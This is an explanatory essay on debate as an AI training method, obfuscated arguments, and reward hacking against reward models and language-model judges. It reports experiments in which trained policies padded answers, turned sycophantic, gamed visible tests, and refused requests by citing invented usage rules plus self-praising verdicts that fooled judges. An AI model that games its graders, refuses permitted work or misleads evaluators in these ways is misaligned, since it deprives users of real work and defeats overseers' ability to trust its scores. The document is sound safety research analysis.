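# What reward hacking against learned judges shows about whether trained debaters would learn to obfuscate

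## What is an obfuscated argument, and what is the worry about training debaters?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue about an answer before a judge, whose verdict decides which one is rewarded. The best-known objection to the method concerns obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false answer that contain a mistake neither model can locate. Nobody has settled whether models trained to win debates would learn to produce them. Much of the evidence people cite comes from the related problem that models trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earned it reward, regularly find errors in the system that rewards them.

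### Debate as a training method

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the original game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer (possibly the same one). They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge, a human in the basic version, sees the question, answers and statements, and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The debaters' rewards are zero-sum.

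Their running example was choosing a holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who heard no more would pick it. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange narrows to one fact that the judge can assess, so the judge never has to compare climates, prices and beaches across the world. Each debater has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other side.

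Many later experiments give the debaters unequal roles. A proposer gives an answer and defends it, and a critic earns reward when the judge rejects that answer. Whether the roles are equal or unequal, the purpose of the debate is training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment, so they do not mind if the critic lies as long as the proposer's answers are correct.

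Irving and colleagues' proposal for using a weak judge to supervise strong models centres on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They called the claim empirical, but they also gave an argument for it from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to fast computation can check a solution that somebody provides, which lets it handle the class of problems called NP. If the same judge watches a debate between two perfect players, it can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

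Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose the proposer claims to know how many primes there are below some 100-digit number, which is too many for any judge to count. The proposer must also give a figure for the lower half of the range, which fixes the figure for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the critic points to a wrong half. The proposer splits that half again, the critic points again, and after about 330 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. The debate settles the question by following only one path through an astronomically large tree.

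The critic has the harder task because it must know at every split which half contains the error. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Learned judges and reward hacking

Training takes far more debates than people have time to read. The 2018 proposal suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most debates. Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described the same arrangement to the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021. Researchers would collect human judgments, train a reward model on them, run reinforcement learning against that model, and update it as the debates changed. Here, a learned judge is any trained model whose score or verdict serves as the reward, such as a reward model fitted to human preferences, a classifier, or a language model with grading instructions. A learned judge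 is frozen if nobody updates it while the debaters train.

Irving and colleagues used a frozen judge in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, which both chose by a search procedure with full access to the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time after a debate in which the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the liars' successes were concentrated on certain digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.

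Reward hacking means gaining reward through errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed provider of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. They propose debate as a possible way to prevent this. The worry is that debate might fail to do so because of obfuscation, a problem particular to debate.

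### What the human debaters found

That reason came from experiments that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, using people in place of machine learning models. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how two debaters with a good grasp of physics argued over short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem, for example, was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the correct answer honestly and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges with at most ten minutes per debate to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time.

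Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions and steered the conversation away from their weak points. The team responded with structure: each side had to break its argument into a few short claims, and every round zoomed in on one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In one debate "the iceberg" meant the ice with its air bubble when that was convenient and the ice alone when it was not. Against this the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate has gone since. (People cannot be copied, so the human games used approximations, such as going back to an earlier round.)

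The remaining tactic came up when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction both must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to derive a difference between the pipes. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where.

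In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question the team had been studying. They also named the problem. In their description, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid, but it is too large for anyone to find those steps by looking through it. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can only answer that every step has a small chance of being wrong.

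A judge who rejected every argument that looks like this would risk rejecting honest ones, because honest arguments can look like this too. Barnes and Christiano expanded two honest arguments into trees of claims and subclaims. With less than half of each tree written out, each already had around 30 claims, and an error in any of a large number of them could invalidate the whole argument. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident. The judge also cannot insist on arguments that mirror how the debater reached the answer, because an expert's reasons often rest on intuitions that a layperson cannot check. Even an honest expert may therefore have to build a longer argument for the judge.

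Barnes said in the interview with Filan that her team had come up with a number of obfuscated arguments and looked them over. She did not think the team had established the problem in a way that should convince others, although she herself was pessimistic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) treats the same work as stronger evidence, on the grounds that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in it, which suggests that debates are likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which studied human debaters who quoted evidence from a text, did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but left open that harder questions might produce them. The physics debates make it plausible that skilled people can build obfuscated arguments on purpose, but they don't measure how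 often such arguments would beat a judge.

### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two primes so large that no known method can recover them in practice. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Both debaters know that it does, because fast tests can determine whether a number is prime without finding its factors.

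The honest debater reports the result of such a test and supplies a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims: there is no prime factor below X, and there is none above X. At least one claim is false. To say which, the honest debater would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and anyone who could reliably answer that question at every split could factor the number. (Strictly, the argument should cover only candidates below the square root of RSA-2048. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and a number that is the product of two different primes has another above it, so if the split covers all numbers the honest debater can always name a false half at the first step.)

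With that repair, exactly one of the two halves is false at each stage, and an honest debater who has to guess picks it half the time. After ten splits, the chance that the debate is still on the branch containing the factor is 1 in 1,024. The debate will almost certainly end at a number that does not divide RSA-2048, where the dishonest debater's claim is true. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, that it must contain a mistake but nobody can say where.

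Barnes and Christiano present this as a simplistic illustration and do not believe it would be a problem for debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and an honest debater might well persuade the judge that a mistake in the correctness proof would be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The judge could then count the opponent's failure to show a mistake in favour of the proof and give no weight to the failure to produce a factor. Judges could also learn to reject all arguments of this type. Barnes and Christiano thought that the physics arguments gave the judge no similar way to tell sound arguments from flawed ones, and they pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years. Their case therefore rests mainly on the physics arguments, for which the evidence is informal.

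### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps with exactly one flaw, and the judge has time to check 20 steps. If neither debater can say where the flaw is, the judge can do no better than to choose steps at random, and will find the flaw with probability 20/1,000, or 2%. In the other 98% of cases, the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as it would if the argument were sound. A judge who initially thought there was a 50% chance of a flaw would still put that chance at 49.5% after 20 clean checks.

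If the critic knew where the flaw was, one check would be enough. Debate's only advantage over random inspection is that the critic knows where to look, and in an obfuscated argument the critic doesn't.

The judge has no good rule for deciding the debate. If the judge accepts the argument whenever the checked steps are correct, the proposer with the flawed argument wins 98% of the time. Rejecting it whenever the critic insists that there is a flaw somewhere would mean also rejecting every honest argument of the same length. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify only arguments that random checking could verify anyway. These arguments are either short enough to check this way or robust, meaning that they fail only if many steps are wrong. For example, if 100 of 1,000 steps had to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, 20 random checks would find at least one of them about 88%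 of the time. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either type.

Researchers who favour debate take this seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe. Its argument includes the claim that the protocol produces the intended answers, and it names obfuscated arguments as the main way this claim could fail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists ways of avoiding them as an area of active research. One attempt is prover-estimator debate, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, in which the critic assigns probabilities to subclaims instead of having to find the false one.

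### From reward hacking to obfuscation

In the physics experiments, someone was assigned to defend the wrong answer, but a training run doesn't assign anyone that job. Irving and colleagues stressed that no one in their game is forced to lie, since each debater may choose what to argue for, and they hoped that training would settle on honest play. Trained debaters would learn to obfuscate only if they discovered during reinforcement learning that it wins debates and kept being rewarded for it, and experiments with humans cannot show that this happens.

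The worry about training debaters draws on reward hacking. Filan raised the general worry with Barnes that a convincing argument is not necessarily valid, and that a system optimized hard enough to be convincing may give up validity. She agreed that this was definitely a problem, but thought many of the versions that first come to mind were relatively fixable. The 2018 paper had already acknowledged that training an AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous", but replied that debate is not special in this respect, because ordinary reinforcement learning agents also learn to fool their reward functions.

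We need five premises to conclude from this that trained debaters would learn an obfuscating strategy, meaning a habit of producing obfuscated arguments across many questions.

1. Learned judges have errors. For some debates the judge's verdict differs from the truth in a systematic way, so that the mistakes do not simply average out over many questions.
2. Optimization finds these errors. It is not enough that a misleading transcript exists among all possible transcripts; training has to move the debaters towards it.
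3. The first two premises hold for arguments in words. A weakness that a search procedure finds in a classifier of images need not have a counterpart in a judge that reads sentences.
4. The exploitation survives an opponent and questions about subclaims. A model that faces a judge alone has nobody to contradict it. In debate a second model earns reward by exposing the first, and the judge or the critic can demand support for any single step.
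5. What training finds is obfuscation. A judge exploit is any output that wins because the judge misjudges what is in front of it, and it may leave the flaw in plain view of a competent critic. With an obfuscated argument the judge can be right about every step that it checks, and the critic still cannot say which of the others is false.

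## What happens when a policy is optimized against a reward model?

The first two premises are that learned judges have errors and that optimization finds them. Both apply to any model trained against a learned scorer, so researchers can test them without running a debate. Later work still starts from the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The models in that paper all belong to the GPT-3 series and are long out of date, but the design is simple enough that others have reused it with newer models.

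### A reward model in place of the truth

Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the judge's score still rises while true quality falls. Detecting it requires a measure of true quality, and collecting human opinions throughout training would cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore used a second reward model's score as a stand-in for true quality. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The team used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy (the model that produces the answers) against one frozen proxy. They did not use the gold score in the optimization, so they could see afterwards where it diverged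 from the proxy score.

The experiments used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Some debate experiments use best-of-n instead of training because it takes less compute.

The amount of optimization here is the KL divergence, measured in nats, between the optimized policy and the original model. It shows how far the policy's outputs have moved from the original model's. To calculate it, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, and average this over the optimized policy's outputs. At 1 nat, the outputs are typically about 2.7 times as likely as before, and at 10 nats, about 22,000 times.

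For best-of-n nobody has to estimate this quantity, because there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from u, the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection changes that answer's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over best-of-n answers, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The best of 1,000 answers is therefore 5.9 nats from the original model, and the best of 60,000 is 10.0 nats from it.

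The derivation assumes that the draws are all different. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) has a bound that also holds when some draws are the same. For example, if the original model already gave the winning answer half the time, selection can move it by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

### The two curves

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and count the gold score from the level of the original policy. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit their results:

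best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α stands for the initial benefit of optimization and β for the strength of the effect that eventually reverses it. The team found these formulas by trial and error, not by deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so they don't expect it to hold for very small d.

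Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The gain there is α²/(4β), and it falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. The score is then 1.25 standard deviations above its starting value. The gain falls only to 1.16 with 60,000 samples and reaches zero at around 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.4 give a peak gain of 1.79 at d = 4.48, or 20 nats, and the gain reaches zero at 148 nats.

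Best-of-n rarely gets far past its peak gold score because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last step produced, and Gao and colleagues saw the KL divergence grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. A long training run can therefore go far past the peak, where the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues also warn against comparing the two methods by KL divergence, since reinforcement learning needs much more of it to get the same result. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

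### What moved the curves

Larger proxies were better. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and for reinforcement learning α hardly changed. Even a modest fall in β matters a lot because the location of the peak depends on it exponentially. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain from 1.79 to 3.09.

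More data also helped, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally hard to overoptimize, whatever their size.

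The size of the policy made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same. This is at most weak reassurance for debate, where the debaters may be much stronger than the judge, because it compares only two policy sizes, both tiny by today's standards.

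The usual precaution against overoptimization is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. The policy followed the same curve but stopped sooner. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), some recent training runs leave the penalty out.

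### Why selection is enough

The best-of-n curve falls even though best-of-n sampling doesn't train the policy. The original model could have given any of the selected answers, and n only affects which one is chosen. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require intent to deceive the judge, or even training against it.

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error that is zero on average. The answer with the highest proxy score will usually have both a high gold score and a positive error. If the gold score and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score is a fixed share of the proxy score, equal to the variance of the gold score divided by the sum of the two variances. If both variances are 1, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 scores about 4.6, of which 2.3 is gold score and 2.3 is error. Gao and colleagues call this effect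 regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

One of their examples shows how messy the results can be for a single question. The policy had to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100, it was a confused answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, and the gold scores treated as truth come from another learned model that sometimes rates answers oddly.

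Random errors of this kind explain why the gold score falls short of the proxy score, but not why it goes down, because with these errors alone the gold score would be a fixed share of the proxy score and would rise with it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failures on answers unlike those it was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy might reward length even where length no longer helps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise says that a good fit on the original distribution of answers doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimized policy produces.

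### Heavy-tailed errors

The shape of the error distribution also matters. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if a reward has a heavy tail under the original policy, other policies can get arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence.

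For example, suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t². One answer in a trillion then has an error above a million. A policy that produces such answers once in 100,000 times raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.00015 nats. Its other answers are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes, and no reasonable KL penalty would prevent this. With normally distributed errors, this doesn't work, because huge errors are so rare that producing them even occasionally requires too large a KL divergence. If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

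Selecting answers by score has a similar effect. If we keep only answers that score above a threshold, raising the threshold at first improves their average quality. But if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed enough, average quality later falls back to that of unselected answers, because extremely high scores then almost always come from extreme errors.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have raised average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy. This suggests that the catastrophic case didn't apply to those models, though the reassuring theorem also assumes independence, which probably doesn't hold in practice.

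### One-off errors and reusable ones

In best-of-n, an answer that gets too high a score by luck on one prompt doesn't affect the answers to later prompts. In reinforcement learning, if one type of answer gets too high a score on many prompts, every update makes that type more common, until producing it becomes a habit. An obfuscating strategy would also have to be a habit, so this difference matters more for debate than the exact shape of the curves. Gao and colleagues also mention policies that actively manipulate the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the curves may no longer hold once models can.

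Simpler habits are easy to produce. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against frozen reward models. The answers of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, more than doubled in length. It also became twice as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed, a form of sycophancy. On programming tasks, the share of solutions that gamed the visible tests instead of solving the problem rose from 4% to 57%.

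Such habits can spread to other tasks. When the team trained a model to exploit the reward only on programming tasks, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36% to 59%, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. Random errors on individual answers would not transfer this way.

### Newer reward models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to find out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. The 2022 work gave no clean formula for this relationship.

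Their theory treats optimization as choosing among independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of n such draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Since log n is close to the KL divergence, this reproduces the initial rise in proportion to d. The comparisons impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the others, so no method can do better than to pick the best of those 2M. The gain therefore cannot grow faster than the square root of log M, however hard one optimizes. (This is a ceiling on the gain. Whether the gold score falls after reaching it depends on how the proxy errs outside its data.)

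To test this, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the best gold score that selection achieved at any n. For the smallest proxy model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score between its differently trained versions, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that model don't clearly favor either logarithmic form. Under both forms, the benefit of more data grows slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

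Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, and left policy training for later. Other work covers part of that gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In a creative-writing experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a policy trained against a language-model judge reached a rating of 803 from a separate reference model, then dropped to 501. Judges that were more accurate on a fixed test set often produced worse policies. The general shape has therefore held across different models, though there is no reason to expect the 2022 coefficients to carry over.

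### Retraining the reward model

All of this concerns frozen judges, whereas the plan that Barnes described for debate was to update the reward model as the debates change. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. Suppose one covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

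R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. In the earlier example, four stages would raise the best gain from 1.79 to about 7.2. Gao and colleagues say this can hold only up to some number of stages.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF with small models. They ran four rounds, each time collecting new gold labels on the latest policy's answers, retraining the proxy and optimizing again. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at distances beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances. Training the proxy on the pooled data from all rounds worked best. But the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every variant tested.

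The formula assumes that each stage starts where the previous one ended. In the experiments, continuing from the last policy did worst, because a policy that had overoptimized was hard to recover. Resetting the policy to its starting point each round was the most reliable, but it loses the accumulated distance that the predicted gains depend on.

A reward model can also change during a single run. *Cooper* (2025) describes a method that updates the reward model and the policy together, and reports less reward hacking. But the method relies on fixed rules that recognize correct answers with high precision, and debate is meant for questions where no such rules exist.

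Other methods look for the reward model's errors before the policy does. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) presents Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to find answers that strong reward models overrate and adds them to the training data. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies that used reward models trained in a similar way drifted less from the original model, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

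Beigi and colleagues turn the search for exploits into a game. They train a "Hacker" policy to get high scores from a frozen reward model while training an "Auditor" to recognize the Hacker's exploits. The Auditor is a small classifier whose input is the reward model's internal activations rather than the answer itself. They then train a new policy on the ordinary reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine, so suspicious answers get little reward.

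The activations do contain information that the final score loses. Among 1,000 high-scoring answers, half of them exploits, the reward model gave the genuine ones 0.91 on average and the exploits 0.89. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Gives up correct answers | Average length in tokens | Games the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
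| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM looks for errors where reward models disagree, and Beigi and colleagues point out that this misses errors that all the models learned from the same data. They say the Auditor outperforms retraining because it monitors the policy throughout training, whereas a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy eventually gets around. That explanation is doubtful because they also freeze the Auditor before the final training begins. A policy under longer or stronger optimization might find the Auditor's errors too. Even in these runs, the policy trained with the Auditor gamed the tests almost five times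 as often as the starting model.

The first two premises are therefore well supported for frozen scorers that give each answer a single number. The errors in the gold-and-proxy experiments are disagreements between a small model and a larger one. Gao and colleagues note that this leaves out another source of error, the difference between what labellers choose and what they want, which probably makes the experiments too optimistic. But the policies were answering instructions, with no opponent to contradict them and a scorer that had no way to query individual steps, so we can't yet infer anything about arguments from their success.

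## What do policies learn when a language model or a person does the grading?

Many developers now use a language model with written grading instructions instead of a reward model. A debate judge would probably be one of these, since it has to follow an exchange of arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton train a single policy against such a judge as a baseline for their debate experiments. A language model can weigh reasons before it gives a score. It also reads everything the policy writes, including text aimed at the judge rather than the user.

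### How a prompt becomes a reward

Developers put the grading rules, the user's request and the policy's answer into a prompt and ask a language model for a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, so they could use the probability-weighted average as the reward. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward is 7.4.

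They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), as did the other 2026 experiments discussed here. The policy writes several answers to each request, eight in this case, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. It divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores, so if seven answers score 7.0 and one scores 7.1, the 7.1 answer is reinforced as strongly as if it had scored 9. A judge's slight preference for something irrelevant can therefore shape the policy, as long as the preference is consistent.

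Other teams give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular request. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula, where w is the weight of a criterion and s is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise:

R = Σ w·s / Σ w

An answer that meets criteria with weights 5 and 2 but misses one with weight 3 gets 0.7.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a prompted judge has instructions that an answer could interfere with. It receives both as one stream of text, so it may act on something in the answer that looks like a rule, a requirement or a finished verdict. Reasoning doesn't remove this weakness, because a judge that accepts a false premise from the answer can reason correctly from there to the wrong score.

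### Reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a language model in place of the gold reward model. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored about 164,000 examples, which the team used to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and were then rewarded in further training for scores close to the gold judge's. The team trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these frozen judges for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

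On a fixed test set, the two types of judge were about equally good. The non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and the reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge. But they had very different effects in training. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got close to the maximum reward, while their gold scores rose for a time and then collapsed. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

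Despite these numbers, the policies' outputs suggest that reasoning judges had not solved the problem. The team read about 100 outputs from one policy, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused the request, citing a usage rule it had made up to fit that request. It then signalled that the answer was over and added an assessment that praised the refusal.

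For example, one user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. The policy replied that the platform didn't allow it to write essays, a rule it had made up. The gold judge treated the rule as real, concluded that refusing was correct, and gave the answer 9 out of 9.

The judge's prompt already contained rules against outputs of this kind, because the researchers had seen some in early experiments. The team added more rules aimed at this particular pattern, but the gold judge still missed it.

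### Do the outputs mislead other judges?

The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answer with one from a baseline model. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, just behind OpenAI's much larger o3 (92.4%) and slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Policies that started from the other two models did less well overall.

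In a smaller experiment, the training judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The resulting policy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. In its outputs, the policy restated the user's request and added requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's, which put the competing answer at a disadvantage.

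The exploit did not always transfer to the gold judge. Some judges had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained against them fooled only the training judge, and the gold judge's scores for those policies fell. Judges that had learned to reason in about 43 tokens instead of 982 also led to more severe reward hacking, as measured by the gold judge.

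Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning matters a great deal. Another possible explanation is that a small judge that reasons like the large gold judge also makes the same mistakes, so whatever fools the small judge tends to fool the gold judge too. The result with GPT-4.1 shows that some of these mistakes are not specific to the gold judge. But GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model, so this is only weak evidence about judges from other developers. Both models date from 2025, and this trick may not work on newer ones.

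The result also means that, in gold-and-proxy experiments generally, a rising gold score isn't good evidence against reward hacking when the gold judge is itself a language model that the policy might fool. A falling gold score is still good evidence of reward hacking.

### Errors in the grader and errors in the rubric

Liu and colleagues found that policies still learned to exploit a judge that graded with a rubric, though having to check specific points might leave a judge less room to be impressed. They gave their largest non-reasoning judge criteria that the gold judge had written for each request, which raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7.

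Grading with a rubric can fail in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these separately with a panel of three models from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. To find the training judge's errors, they had the panel mark the same answers against the same rubrics, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three members rejected it. To find the rubric's errors, they had the panel compare answers both with and without the rubric.

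They trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). In a test before training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 24% of science criteria, wrongly accepting 19.8% and wrongly rejecting only 4.4%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes the same tendency to accept too much in rubric judges generally. This tendency matters for training because false acceptances are the errors that a policy can exploit.

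With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had started crediting since the last check. The share of these criteria that the panel unanimously rejected grew during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

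The steep rise in the training reward is stronger evidence than the growing share of wrong credits that the policy is getting better at exploiting the judge. Inconsistent marking alone would not produce the steep rise, but it could make the share of wrong credits grow. Once real improvement stops, a judge that marks inconsistently will still credit some new criteria, and most of those credits will be wrong.

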